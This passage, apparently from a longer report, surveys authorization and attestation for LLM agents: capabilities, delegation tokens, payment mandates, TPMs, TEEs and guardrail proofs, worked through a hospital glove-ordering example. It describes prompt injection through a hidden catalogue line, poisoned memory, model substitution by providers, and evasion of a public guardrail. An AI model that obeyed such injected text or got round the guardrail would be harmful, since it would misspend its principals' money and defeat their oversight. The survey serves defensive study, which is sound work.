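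Caveats can also require evidence from other systems, so the purchasing office could require a fresh proof from the hospital's budget system with every order. But checking a macaroon takes the secret key, which only the supplier has, so an outside auditor cannot do it. Birgisson and colleagues concede that the only real advantages of macaroons over older public-key designs are efficiency and ease of adoption. A macaroon is also a bearer token, so a thief can use it within the limits of its caveats unless one of them ties it to a key or a network address.

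### The confused deputy

The classic argument for capabilities comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells it as a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler from a system directory called SYSX and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also stored statistics in SYSX on which language features people used, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

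SYSX also contained the billing file, BILL. A customer learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the name of the file for debugging output. The customer had no right to write to BILL, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some users had legitimate access to that directory and might want their output there. It could refuse to write to BILL by name, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler for each new one. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler an extra permission for a different purpose.

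According to Hardy, the compiler was a deputy with authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and it had no way to specify which authority to use for a given file. Tymshare added a command for switching between them, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities.

In a capability system, the customer gives the compiler a capability instead of a file name. The capability both identifies a file and permits writing to it. A customer who isn't allowed to write to BILL has no capability for that file and so can't give the compiler one. The compiler has its own capability for the statistics file and uses it only for statistics.

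### A deputy that chooses from what it reads

An agent built on a language model is also a deputy, because it has the hospital's authority and reads text written by strangers. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an essay from the security company Semgrep, predicts that such agents will multiply the number of deputies that someone can confuse, and recommends capabilities as the remedy.

Capabilities would help with a weakness that Otsuka and colleagues describe in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Once an agent has logged in to an MCP server, it can use every tool there, and all the tools run with the server's own privileges. Someone can therefore use a harmless-looking input to get a tool to do something sensitive, much as the Tymshare customer used the compiler. If each tool had a capability only for the data it needs, there would be less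 access to misuse.

But capabilities cannot prevent every confused deputy attack. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, proves this for a small programming language. Under the paper's basic definition, a program is free of such attacks if, for every protected location, the attacker either has no influence on what the program leaves there or could have written the same value directly. In one counterexample, a program copies a value from a location the attacker can write to into one the attacker cannot. The attacker neither names the protected location nor supplies a capability. The program uses its own capability for its usual purpose, but with the attacker's value. Rajani and colleagues compare this to an attack in which a web server passes a visitor's malicious text to a database.

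The glove order can go wrong in the same way if the catalogue page contains a hidden line telling purchasing agents that the minimum order is now 550 boxes. The agent then orders 550 boxes from the intended supplier for $4,950, which is within its limit. A caveat could fix the delivery address, which the hospital knows in advance, so that an injected address would fail. It can't fix the quantity in the same way, because the hospital uses the agent to work that out.

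Rajani and colleagues propose labeling each value by the least trusted source that influenced it, and refusing to write a value with a low label to a protected location. If the labels also reflect what influenced the choice of program branch, this prevents every confused deputy attack in their language. Strict enforcement would also block every order that depends on a catalogue, so they let programmers endorse particular steps, deliberately accepting outside influence there. In their version of the compiler story, the customer's program is allowed to affect the customer's bill, since longer programs cost more.

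It is hard to see where a language model would fit into this. Any part of its input may affect any part of its output, so a cautious tracker would give nearly everything the agent does a low label. Someone would then have to endorse the agent's decision to buy, and would need a way other than the label to tell a good decision from a bad one.

### Delegation tokens for language-model agents

South and colleagues adapt OAuth to these agents through OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that handles logins. Their framework uses three tokens.

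- The user's ID token describes the person. An OpenID Provider, such as Google or an employer's login service, signs it, just as it does for an ordinary login.
- The agent-ID token describes the agent. It contains a unique identifier and may add attributes like those that Chan and colleagues proposed. The user first registers the agent with the provider, so that a service can verify the token there.
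- The delegation token ties the two together. The user signs it, and it contains references to both of the other tokens, for instance their hashes, along with conditions such as an expiry time or an address for checking revocation. It may also state the agent's goal and limits on its scope.

In one example, the limits are a list of approved websites, permitted actions and a maximum amount to spend. The officer would sign these limits before the agent opens the catalogue. Her signature therefore covers the range of orders she would accept, but does not cover the product, quantity, price and address of the actual order unless she fixed them beforehand.

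Someone has to write the agent's limits, and few purchasing officers write access policies. South and colleagues suggest that the user describe the permissions in ordinary English, have a language model translate them into formal rules, and then review the result. This is convenient, but the translation can introduce errors. The model may misread a phrase like "nothing too expensive", the officer may miss the mistake, and a prompt injection may lead the model to write a more permissive rule than she asked for. South and colleagues don't consider plain-language permissions reliable enough to use alone, and would base security on formal rules about which resources an agent can reach, because those still hold after someone has tricked the model. They leave evaluating the translation step to future work.

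*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) specifies the contents of a token in more detail. It requires claims for the agent's type, model, provider and instance, and for whoever most recently delegated authority to the agent. It recommends a statement of purpose and makes constraints and a record of the whole delegation chain optional. The authorization server signs the token. The proposal defines no claim for a product, quantity, price or delivery address. A hospital could include a spending limit in the constraints, but the supplier would have to understand the format the hospital used.

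### Signed purchase mandates

Payment companies have gone further and designed signatures for individual purchases. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a buyer's authorization is a signed mandate, with one mandate for the checkout and another for the payment. Each can be open, stating limits for a purchase the agent has yet to choose, or closed, referring to one particular purchase.

The closed version of AP2's Checkout Mandate contains a hash of a document in which the merchant describes the checkout. The merchant signs the document, and the signature on the mandate covers the hash, so a later change to the document would show. AP2 doesn't prescribe what the document contains, except when merchants use AP2 with a companion standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol. Otherwise, whether the signatures cover the delivery address or the number of gloves in a box depends on what the merchant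 includes. An earlier version of AP2 was more specific, with a "Cart Mandate" that contained the identities of payer and payee, the payment method, the products, the destination, the amount and the currency.

The open version of the checkout mandate can limit the purchase to certain merchants and items. If the officer signs one for nitrile gloves from this supplier, the supplier can check that the order stays within her limits, but it can't tell from the mandate whether she would have wanted 550 boxes.

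Even a closed mandate depends on what the buyer sees and how carefully she reads it. AP2's *Payment Mandate* specifies that the shopping agent writes the content and a "trusted surface", a screen the agent doesn't control, shows it to the user. If the agent has picked up the false minimum order from the catalogue, the officer's phone will correctly show 550 boxes for $4,950. She may notice, or assume the agent had a reason. Her signature would be genuine either way, and the mandate would not show what the agent had read.

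Mastercard developed a similar scheme with Google called *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, which is still a draft at version 0.1. It uses a chain of signed credentials and is meant to provide cryptographic evidence that an agent stayed within the scope its user gave it. According to Legal Context Protocol, a website on agent commerce, the card issuer ties a consumer's identity to a payment card for about a year in the first layer, and the consumer signs constraints such as spending limits in the second. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, says that VI also records the resulting transaction, and that the consumer has to pass a biometric check before the agent can complete a purchase.

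A consumer who is present approves the actual cart, but if she is absent, her signature covers only the constraints, so any purchase within them passes, including one she would have rejected. Pico (2026), a vendor with a competing interest, argues that Verifiable Intent proves the cardholder gave authorization but not that the agent can be trusted. That fairly describes every scheme in this group. Mastercard leaves some of the judgment to merchants. According to The Paypers, a trade publication, the record is supposed to help them decide whether to ask the consumer for another confirmation in more autonomous purchases.

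### Two hundred authorized orders

All these limits apply to an agent that can act much faster than a purchasing officer. Suppose the hospital becomes cautious and allows only $200 per order, with a token that expires after 10 minutes. The supplier's system accepts one order every 3 seconds. Ten minutes is 600 seconds, so before the token expires the agent can place

$$\frac{600}{3} = 200 \text{ orders}$$

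and at $200 each they come to $40,000. The agent may be stuck in a loop, or an attacker may be directing it through text on a web page. Either way, the supplier finds a valid token and an amount within the limit all 200 times. A shorter lifetime would help against a thief who has copied the token. It does little here, because the harness will normally fetch a new token when the old one expires.

A cap of $1,000 on total spending reduces the possible loss by a factor of 40. The supplier accepts five orders and refuses the sixth, but the five arrive within 12 seconds, and the cap doesn't ensure that any of them is correct. It also blocks later genuine orders, so an attacker can still leave the hospital short of gloves.

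The cap is harder to enforce than a limit on each order because it requires a running total. A supplier that uses macaroons checks the caveats against one request at a time, which doesn't show how much the agent has already spent. If the supplier keeps a separate total for each token, the agent gets another $1,000 with every renewal, or up to $6,000 an hour. If the hospital buys from five suppliers and each keeps its own total, the agent can spend $5,000. One shared total, kept by the hospital or its bank, would solve both problems, but every supplier would have to check it before accepting an order. Verifiable Intent's constraints include budget periods as well as caps on amounts, according to Linas, a financial technology newsletter, so they are evidently meant to limit cumulative spending.

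The hospital may have to pay for orders it did not want. South and colleagues point to the legal doctrine of apparent authority, under which a principal can be responsible for acts that a reasonable outsider would think the agent had permission to perform, even if the principal never gave that permission. But the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, encourages trading partners to agree on security procedures. If one of them skips an agreed procedure that would have caught an error, the other may be able to avoid the consequences. A supplier that had agreed to the $1,000 cap and then ignored it would have a weak claim against the hospital. South and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows how courts will apply these doctrines to autonomous software.

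### Chains of agents

The supplier's task is harder when the agent placing the order got its authority from another agent. The nested "act" claims list the agents involved, but the list is only as reliable as the server that wrote it. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a mailing-list write-up, points out that the entries are not individually signed. Someone with two genuine tokens could combine entries from each into a chain of delegations that never happened.

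For example, one token might record that the purchasing agent delegated to the logistics agent, and another that a scheduling agent delegated to a courier's agent. A spliced token would show the purchasing agent delegating directly to the courier's agent. An attacker can't splice chains by editing a signed token, because the server's signature covers the whole token. The danger seems to come from servers that copy a chain into a new token without checking each step.

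The write-up lists OIDC-A among the affected specifications. Nagabhushanaradhya requires a relying party to check that the steps are in chronological order, that it trusts the issuer of each one, that the recipient of one step is the delegator of the next, and that permissions never grow. But the relying party has to check signatures only on steps that have them, so a careful forger could choose unsigned entries whose names, dates and permissions pass the other checks.

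*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for extending and validating these chains. The Internet-Draft has six variants, which differ in how much of the chain later parties see and in whether they provide for verifying the chain or only declare it. Hiding part of a chain protects business relationships but leaves the supplier with less to check.

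Even if every step is signed, permissions can be hard to compare because, as Otsuka and colleagues note, services have no common vocabulary for scopes. If the hospital's system grants "procurement: basic" and the next company's system turns this into "create orders", a computer can't tell whether the permission became narrower or wider. South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent translate its instructions into a precise rule and send the rule back for approval before it starts work. Either the user or the first agent can approve the translation, but if the first agent does, one language model may be checking another's interpretation.

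### Withdrawing authority and asking for consent

Suppose the officer discovers the runaway orders after one minute. If her only safeguard is the token's expiry, the agent can place another 180 orders, worth $36,000, in the remaining nine minutes. Birgisson and colleagues list several faster ways to end a credential's use. The supplier can check a revocation list for each order, which stops the agent at once if the list is up to date. Or the macaroon can require a recent proof from the hospital's budget system. If the supplier accepts proofs up to 30 seconds old, the agent can place about ten more orders after the hospital stops issuing them. Both methods make ordering depend on another system that may be slow or out of service.

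Withdrawal also has to reach any agents further down the chain. With macaroons this is fairly simple, because every restricted copy depends on the same original key, and the supplier can invalidate them all by discarding it. But this also cuts off copies that were working properly. Token exchange produces separate tokens with their own expiry times, so cancelling the purchasing agent's token may leave the logistics agent's in force unless the server has linked them. OIDC-A has an optional identifier for each delegation step that a server could use to link them.

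The hospital could instead require the officer to approve each purchase. OAuth normally requires her to be at a browser, but an extension called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication sends the request to her phone, so the agent can ask for approval hours after she last interacted with it. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this can keep up with autonomous agents. In the runaway-orders example, she would receive 200 requests in ten minutes.

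People who see too many requests start approving them without reading them, which South and colleagues call prompt fatigue. They recommend fixed rules for routine actions and personal approval for rare or sensitive ones. Someone has to decide in advance which actions are sensitive. A rule requiring the officer's approval for any order above $1,000 would have protected her from the 550 boxes, but all 200 of the $200 orders would have gone through without her approval.

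### Extending OAuth or replacing it

Otsuka and colleagues conclude that identity systems designed for people can't simply be extended to agents, and that the infrastructure must be designed from first principles. OAuth is designed for cases where a person is present to consent and passes authority once, to one program. Often neither condition holds for agents.

Supporters of extending the existing standards reply that these already provide much of what agents need. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* points out that acting on someone's behalf is an old problem, and that a token with separate claims for user and agent already gives an auditable link between them. South and colleagues add that OpenID Connect has well-tested software for renewing tokens, revoking them and restricting them to one service, which a new system would have to rebuild. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness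 (2026) likewise argues that the building blocks exist, but that different kinds of token describe the acting party inconsistently, which his draft tries to fix.

South and colleagues acknowledge that a user may have to log in separately at every service the agent will visit, and that the OpenID Provider can see which services those are. They suggest that verifiable credentials, which don't depend on a central provider, could eventually take over some of the work, and that combining them with OpenID may be the most practical choice for now.

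The extenders have the better case when authority passes once, from an officer to her agent. The glove supplier can already require a token that names both, and it can add its own running total without waiting for a new standard. But Otsuka and colleagues are right that the supplier has no production-ready way to verify the whole chain when an order has passed through agents at three companies, and the proposed methods are still drafts.

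## Checking what software and model the agent runs

Suppose an intruder got into the hospital's server last night and edited the harness so that every tenth order goes to a different address. The edited program can still use the agent's key and token, so this morning's order for gloves passes the checks on identity and authority. To detect the change, the supplier needs evidence about the software itself, from a source the intruder couldn't alter.

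### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. A small piece of unchangeable code starts the firmware, which starts the boot loader, which starts the operating system, which eventually starts the harness. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before running it and passes the hash to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the kind of security chip that Sokolov emulated in his trial.

The chip keeps these measurements in platform configuration registers. Software can't write a value of its choice to a register. It can only "extend" the register with a new measurement $m$, and the chip then calculates

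$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \parallel m)$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $\parallel$ joins two strings end to end. If the register starts at zero and the computer measures the boot loader ($m_1$), the operating system ($m_2$) and the harness ($m_3$), the register ends up as

$$H(H(H(0 \parallel m_1) \parallel m_2) \parallel m_3)$$

The edited harness changes $m_3$ and therefore the final value. To restore the expected value, the intruder would need a string that produces it when joined to the present value and hashed, and nobody knows a practical way to find one. Arthur and Challener, in *Platform Configuration Registers*, explain that a one-way hash is used so that nobody can remove a measurement. Restarting the computer clears the register, but then the operating system measures the edited harness again.

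To read the registers remotely, the supplier's verifier sends a fresh nonce. The chip signs the nonce and the register values with a key that never leaves the chip, producing a "quote". The verifier checks the quote, then compares the register values with reference values for software it accepts. Anyone with the approved files can calculate a reference value in advance. For example, 3mdeb (2020) wrote a short script that repeats the chip's calculation for its boot software.

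Comparing only the final value soon becomes impractical. If a server loads 40 components and each has three acceptable versions, there are $3^{40}$ acceptable final values, or about $10^{19}$. So the server also sends a log of the individual measurements. The verifier recomputes the chain of hashes from the log, confirms that the result matches the signed register, and looks up each entry in a list of 120 known hashes. If an intruder edits the log, the recomputed result no longer matches the signed value.

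*Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay) describes a workflow for checking the software on equipment such as routers. Routers are relatively easy to check because the manufacturer usually supplies all the software and can publish the hashes. A hospital's server runs programs from many companies, and every security patch changes a hash. If the supplier's list of accepted hashes is a week out of date, it will reject hospitals that have installed that week's patches and accept those that haven't.

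The registers also record only what the computer loaded, so an intruder who exploits a bug in the running harness without changing its file leaves every measurement unchanged.

### Attesting a whole virtual machine

If the hospital rents its server from a cloud company, someone who controls that company's systems could read or alter the agent's memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. Intel's SGX, an early version, protects a selected part of one application. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system that shares a physical server with others. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so even the hypervisor, the cloud company's program for running virtual machines, can't read it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) lists TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA as the most mature options for agents.

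*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains how to set up such a machine so that an outsider can check everything on it. For the hospital's agent, the procedure would be roughly as follows.

1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its firmware, the kernel of its operating system, the kernel's settings and a small initial file system.
2. A program in that file system checks the hash of the disk before anything runs from it. The first measurement therefore indirectly covers the harness on the disk too.
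3. The harness generates a key pair inside the machine.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the supplier's nonce and a hash of the new public key.
5. The supplier checks the report and uses that public key to open an encrypted connection.

The key in step 4 lets the supplier confirm that the machine described in the report is the one at the other end of the connection. Without it, an intruder could run the edited harness on one computer and forward a genuine report from another.

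An ordinary protected virtual machine doesn't cover the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that language models usually run on. Nvidia's H100 and later chips can attest themselves and exchange encrypted data with the virtual machine. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on one H100 running a model with 8 billion parameters. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected system produced 943 tokens (word fragments) per second instead of 971, less than 3% fewer, and the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. The main obstacles are therefore not speed but that the company running the model has to choose to offer attestation, and somebody has to publish the software and the hashes to compare the attestation with.

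### Attempts to attest more than a hash

A matching hash identifies the software but doesn't show how it behaves, which is what the supplier would rather know. Two programs with different hashes can do the same thing, and a program with the right hash can still be badly written. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to attest something closer to behavior.

Farmer, Guttman and Swarup proposed *state appraisal* for mobile agents in 1996. A mobile agent's code stays the same as it moves between hosts, so its author can sign the code, but its data changes at every host and a dishonest host can tamper with it. Their example is an agent that compares two airlines' fares and then books two seats. The losing airline's server changes the two to a hundred, so the agent fills the other airline's flight with reservations nobody will use. To prevent this, the agent's author and its owner each attach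 a function that examines the agent's data. Before running the agent, the next host runs these functions to calculate which permissions the agent should have in its current state. If the number of seats breaks a rule, the agent gets no permission to book.

A signature on the code could not have done this, but the functions catch only the kinds of tampering that somebody anticipated. If the dishonest airline had instead added 20% to its rival's recorded fare, the data would have looked normal. The false minimum order of 550 boxes also looks normal, because a hospital could plausibly buy that many.

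*Proof-carrying code*, which George Necula presented in 1997, replaces trust in the programmer with a mathematical proof. The host publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may read only certain parts of memory. The programmer sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The host derives from the code a logical formula that must be true for the program to be safe, and checks that the proof establishes it. Finding the proof can be hard, but checking it is quick and mechanical, and the host needs no signature. If someone tampers with the program in transit, either the proof fails or the altered program still obeys the policy.

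The difficulty is writing the policy. A formula can express memory safety but not "orders the gloves the hospital needs", and nobody can derive such a property from the billions of numbers in a language model. The method also assumes that the host has the code. The glove supplier receives only messages, so it would still need attestation to know that the hospital was running the program the proof covers.

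Haldar, Chandra and Franz proposed *semantic remote attestation* in 2004, partly because ordinary attestation handles patches badly. They put a trusted language virtual machine, like the one that runs Java programs, between the hardware and the application. The remote party checks only the virtual machine's hash. The virtual machine then inspects the application, monitors it as it runs, and reports on properties the remote party asks about. They tried the idea on a file-sharing network and on a system that spreads a large computation over many people's computers.

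A layer like this could tell the supplier that the hospital's harness sends orders only to approved suppliers, whichever version of the harness it is. But the layer can report only on what it can see, which is code, calls and data. If the model asks for 550 boxes, the layer sees a permitted call with a number in it. (Later work on control-flow attestation records which path a program took, with much the same difficulty.)

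In *property-based attestation*, which Sadeghi and Stüble proposed in the same year, a third party examines a software configuration and certifies that it has some property, such as keeping different customers' data apart. The hospital proves that its server has a certified configuration without revealing which one. This keeps the hospital's choice of software private and stops a supplier from turning away customers who use a competitor's products. The supplier also no longer needs its own list of hashes. Somebody still has to establish that each new version has the property and withdraw the certificate if a flaw turns up. The scheme leaves open how to establish that an agent has a property when its behavior depends on what it reads.

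### Which parts of an LLM agent get measured

The agent that orders gloves is only partly made of code. Some of what determines its behavior arrives after the computer takes a measurement.

| Part | When it arrives | What a hash can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Before the start | It is the approved program |
| Model weights | Before the start, if the model runs on the same machine | They are the approved weights |
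| System prompt | Usually before the start, but often easy to edit | The wording is the approved wording |
| Tools | Local ones before the start; remote ones stay on other computers | A local tool is the approved code |
| Memory | Grows as the agent works | Nobody has altered it since the agent saved it |
| Retrieved text | During the run | Which text the model received, if the harness hashes it |

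Parts that arrive early can cause trouble even when their hashes are correct. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) point out in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that a model poisoned during training will pass attestation, because the poisoned weights are the ones on the approved list. Among the parts that arrive late, text can redirect the agent as effectively as new code. When the hidden line in the catalogue makes the agent order 550 boxes instead of 400, the harness, the weights and the system prompt all still match. If the agent saves the false minimum to memory as a fact about this supplier, it will order 550 boxes next month even after the hidden line is removed.

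Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, try to combine as many of these parts as possible in one report. Their system, Omega, runs many agents inside a single protected virtual machine, on a layer called the Trusted Agent Platform. Giving each agent its own protected machine would be slow, since each took about 18 seconds to start, and would limit a server with AMD's hardware to about 500 agents.

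Omega saves time by reusing earlier measurements. It attests the hardware, the GPU and the platform once, which took 8.3 seconds in tests. It measures a model (15.6 seconds) and an agent (1.6 seconds) when it first loads them. For each request, it hashes only the input, the user's policy and the result, which took about 0.2 seconds. It combines these hashes with the stored measurements in a signed report. Repeating every step for each request would take almost 26 seconds.

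For the glove order, such a report would show which model and agent produced the order, and from what request. Bodea and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols. They proved that if a user accepts a report, a genuine Omega system computed that result for that request, provided the hardware attests correctly. Omega's design also assumes that a component behaves according to its measurement once the system has validated it. This assumption rules out very little for a language model, because a model that obeys a hidden instruction in a catalogue is still behaving according to its measurement.

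For this reason Omega also checks every tool call against a policy that the agent can't change. In one of the paper's examples, the agent reads an injected claim that guitars must always be bought in pairs, and a policy that allows one purchase blocks the second. A similar limit would stop a runaway series of glove orders, but not a single order for 550 boxes. The prototype didn't yet include the hardware barriers between agents and platform, and the team tested it without the trusted boot that the design calls for. The team estimates that the barriers would add at most 0.03% to the running time, but nobody has tested how well the barriers hold.

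Hashing the late-arriving text still helps settle disputes. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) designs a system for a funding agency whose applicants might hide instructions to the model in their proposals, for instance in white text on a white background. The system hashes the original file, removes whatever a human reader couldn't see, notes anything suspicious, and hashes the cleaned text. A signed record then ties both hashes to the model, the scoring rules and the result. If the hospital's harness did this with catalogue pages, it could later prove which version of the page led to the order for 550 boxes. Bicakci notes that attestation doesn't certify that a decision is good. A false minimum order in visible text would survive the cleaning and still produce a valid hash.

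*The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026) proposes a way for an agent to prove that it runs an approved model and policy without revealing either. PTV ties the agent to a TPM or similar chip and can use a zero-knowledge proof, a method of proving a statement without disclosing the data behind it. The draft says the agent proves that it executed a task correctly on an authorized model, but the statement it gives as an example is only that the hash of the agent's configuration matches an enrolled value. The prototype generates a proof in about 187 milliseconds, which is consistent with proving the narrower statement. By comparison, zkLLM, a system that proves a language model's computation, needs 803 seconds for one prompt on a 13-billion-parameter model.

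Damodaran acknowledges that PTV doesn't detect weights replaced or retrained after enrollment, drift after an agent summarizes its own history, or a successful prompt injection. He says a valid attestation of an agent that has drifted gives a "false signal" that its behavior is unchanged. The draft is an individual submission, and its expiry date was October 7, 2026.

### Models behind a remote API

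The hospital may not have the weights. Many agents run their harness on one computer and send the text to a model company's servers through an API. In that case, a measurement of the hospital's server covers the code that contacts the model company, but not the model. The encrypted connection establishes whose server answered, but not which model it ran, so the hospital has to trust the company about that.

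A company may have reasons to run a different model from the one it advertises. A smaller model or a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits, is cheaper to run. A company might also reroute requests when its servers are busy, without meaning harm. Cai and colleagues tested several ways for a customer to detect such a substitution from the outside.

- Asking the model what it is. Models usually gave the name of their family, but questions about size or quantization got correct answers less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction to claim to be Llama, Meta's model, was often enough to change the answer.
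- Recognizing the style. Earlier work could tell different companies' models apart with about 98% accuracy. When Cai and colleagues compared models with their own quantized copies, the accuracy was around 50%, which is no better than guessing.
- Setting an exam. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.17% and its quantized copy 77.84%. A dishonest company could also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.
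- Comparing many answers statistically with those of a trusted copy. This had some success with a quantized 70-billion-parameter model, but when only 20% of the answers came from the substitute, the test raised the alarm about as often as it would have by accident.
- Comparing log probabilities, the scores a model assigns to each possible next token. This gave the clearest signal. It requires a copy of the weights, though, and a company can simply stop publishing the scores.

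Honest companies can fail such tests too. Cai and colleagues switched off the randomness in the model's choice of words and compared 100 answers from commercial services with the same model's answers on their own machines. None matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software. The researchers conclude that no software test can reliably catch a company determined to cheat.

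*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a test for relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. The test makes a fingerprint of each claimed model from a reference service and compares the relay's answers with it. It covers 16 models from 10 families and is also meant to estimate what share of requests a relay diverts to another model. The auditor needs at least one service known to run the genuine model.

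*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) gets a stronger signal by requiring the company that runs the model to return extra data with every answer. This data is a compressed version of the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it produces internally as it processes a prompt. A small program on the customer's side uses the data to predict a label that it also calculates directly from the prompt. Sun and colleagues trained this predictor on the genuine model's hidden states, so it predicts poorly from those of another model.

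In the first version of the test, a dishonest company could skip the model and calculate a list of numbers that gave the right label, which worked 99.9% of the time. To prevent this, the customer now has a secret that affects the label and that the company never sees. With this secret, the test wrongly accused an honest company in 3.5% of queries on average and missed a substitute model in fewer than 3%. If the queries are independent, as Sun and colleagues assume, 30 of them reduce both error rates to below one in 100,000. The check takes less than a hundredth of a second.

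Because SVIP judges each answer separately, mixing real and substitute answers should hide less than it did in the statistical comparison. An honest company fails about 3.5% of the checks. One that diverts a fifth of its requests would fail roughly

$$0.2 \times 0.98 + 0.8 \times 0.035 \approx 0.22$$

or 22% of them, which a customer would notice fairly soon. But the main tests matched models of 13 to 70 billion parameters against substitutes of 7 billion or fewer, and a quantized copy of the same model is a harder case. The method also requires public weights, so it can't check the proprietary models that many agents use. And it relies on a trusted platform to train the predictor, hand out the secrets and replace them regularly. After a few hundred prompts with the same secret, a cheat can learn to make a small model's hidden states look like a large one's.

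Cai and colleagues prefer to run the model in a TEE and hash the weights there. Anyone can calculate the expected hash of a public model. For a proprietary model, the hash shows only whether the same name always refers to the same weights, but this would at least reveal a silent change. This approach could also help the glove supplier. If the hospital's harness accepts only models with a valid attestation, a supplier that has verified the harness also knows that the model was checked. Forough and colleagues found no widely established system that combines the checks in this way for agents.

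### Proof-of-Guardrail

Some of the difficulty comes from trying to attest everything about the agent. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) attest only the guardrail, a filter that inspects an agent's inputs and outputs and can block them. Developers often say their agents have such a filter, but users can't check this. The developer may not want to reveal the agent itself, since its system prompt could be a trade secret.

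The guardrail in their system is open source, and a wrapper program encloses it and controls everything the agent sends and receives.

1. The TEE loads the wrapper and measures it. Because the code is public, any user can calculate the same hash.
2. The developer loads the private agent into the wrapper. This happens after the measurement, so the hash reveals nothing about the agent.
3. A user sends an instruction $x$. The agent works on it, the guardrail checks the traffic, and the wrapper produces a response $r$.
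4. The wrapper calculates $d = \mathrm{Hash}(x, r)$, and the TEE signs a document containing $d$ and the measurement.
5. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with the hash of the public code, and recalculates $d$ from the instruction and the response.

If all of this matches, the response came from a program that contains the declared guardrail. Jin and colleagues built the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and answer messages on platforms such as Telegram, and ran it in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. In their tampering tests, changing a line of the guardrail's code produced a different measurement in all 10 attempts. Changing a random byte of the signed document invalidated the signature in all 100 attempts, and changing the response produced a different hash in all 100. These results show that the software computes hashes and checks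 signatures correctly, as one would expect. They don't test whether someone could break into the enclave.

The protection made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower. On one set of prompts, a typical response took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Producing the signed document added 98 milliseconds, and the user needed 5 milliseconds to check it. The computer cost about 18.5 times as much, $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, mainly because the enclave has to keep a whole operating system and all the guardrail's software in memory. That is about $4.60 a day, which would be negligible for a hospital but might matter to someone who runs a free chatbot.

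How much this helps the user depends on the guardrail. Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, on real conversations. It missed 46% of unsafe items (a recall of 0.54), and the user would receive each missed item with a valid proof. About four in ten of the items it flagged were actually safe (a precision of 0.59). A second guardrail, which checks facts by searching the web, caught 81% of false statements.

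Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also study it and deliberately use wordings that it lets through. Or the agent, which nobody has measured, might exploit a flaw in the wrapper to run commands inside the enclave and bypass the filter. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing developers to load only prompts, not executable code, and say that no one should advertise the proof as a proof of safety.

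Two details of the experiment weaken the proof further. The wrapper called Llama Guard through OpenRouter, a service outside the enclave, so the measurement covers the instruction to consult the guardrail but not the model that gave the verdict. If that model were replaced, the measurement would not change. The agent's own model, GPT-5.1, also ran outside the enclave. In the Telegram version, the signed hash covers only the response, so a developer could present an attested "yes" to a harmless question as the answer to a different one, unless the response makes clear what the question was.

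The usefulness of a proof like this to the glove supplier would depend mainly on how well the guardrail detects bad orders. A filter for toxic language would pass an order for 550 boxes. A rule against unfamiliar delivery addresses would be simple enough to work, and the supplier could verify that the hospital's agent had applied it to this order without seeing the agent's prompt.

### Attacks on the attestation hardware

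Each of these TEE schemes ultimately relies on a signature made with a key that is supposed to stay inside the hardware. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups showed that an attacker can sometimes obtain the key, or a genuine signature on a false claim.

Some of the attacks need physical access to the server. In TEE.fail, which American researchers published in October 2025, the attacker connects an inexpensive device between the processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. The same data at the same place in memory always gives the same encrypted text, and the researchers used the resulting patterns to recover attestation keys. They could then use such a key to sign reports for software that wasn't running in a TEE. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

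Other attacks need only control of the hypervisor, which a TEE is supposed to defend against. In 2025, Swiss researchers found that they could fake attestation reports by interfering while an AMD processor was setting up its memory protection. StackWarp, an attack that researchers in Germany published in January 2026, changed the course of programs running inside a protected machine on AMD processors. AMD treated both as faults and issued fixes.

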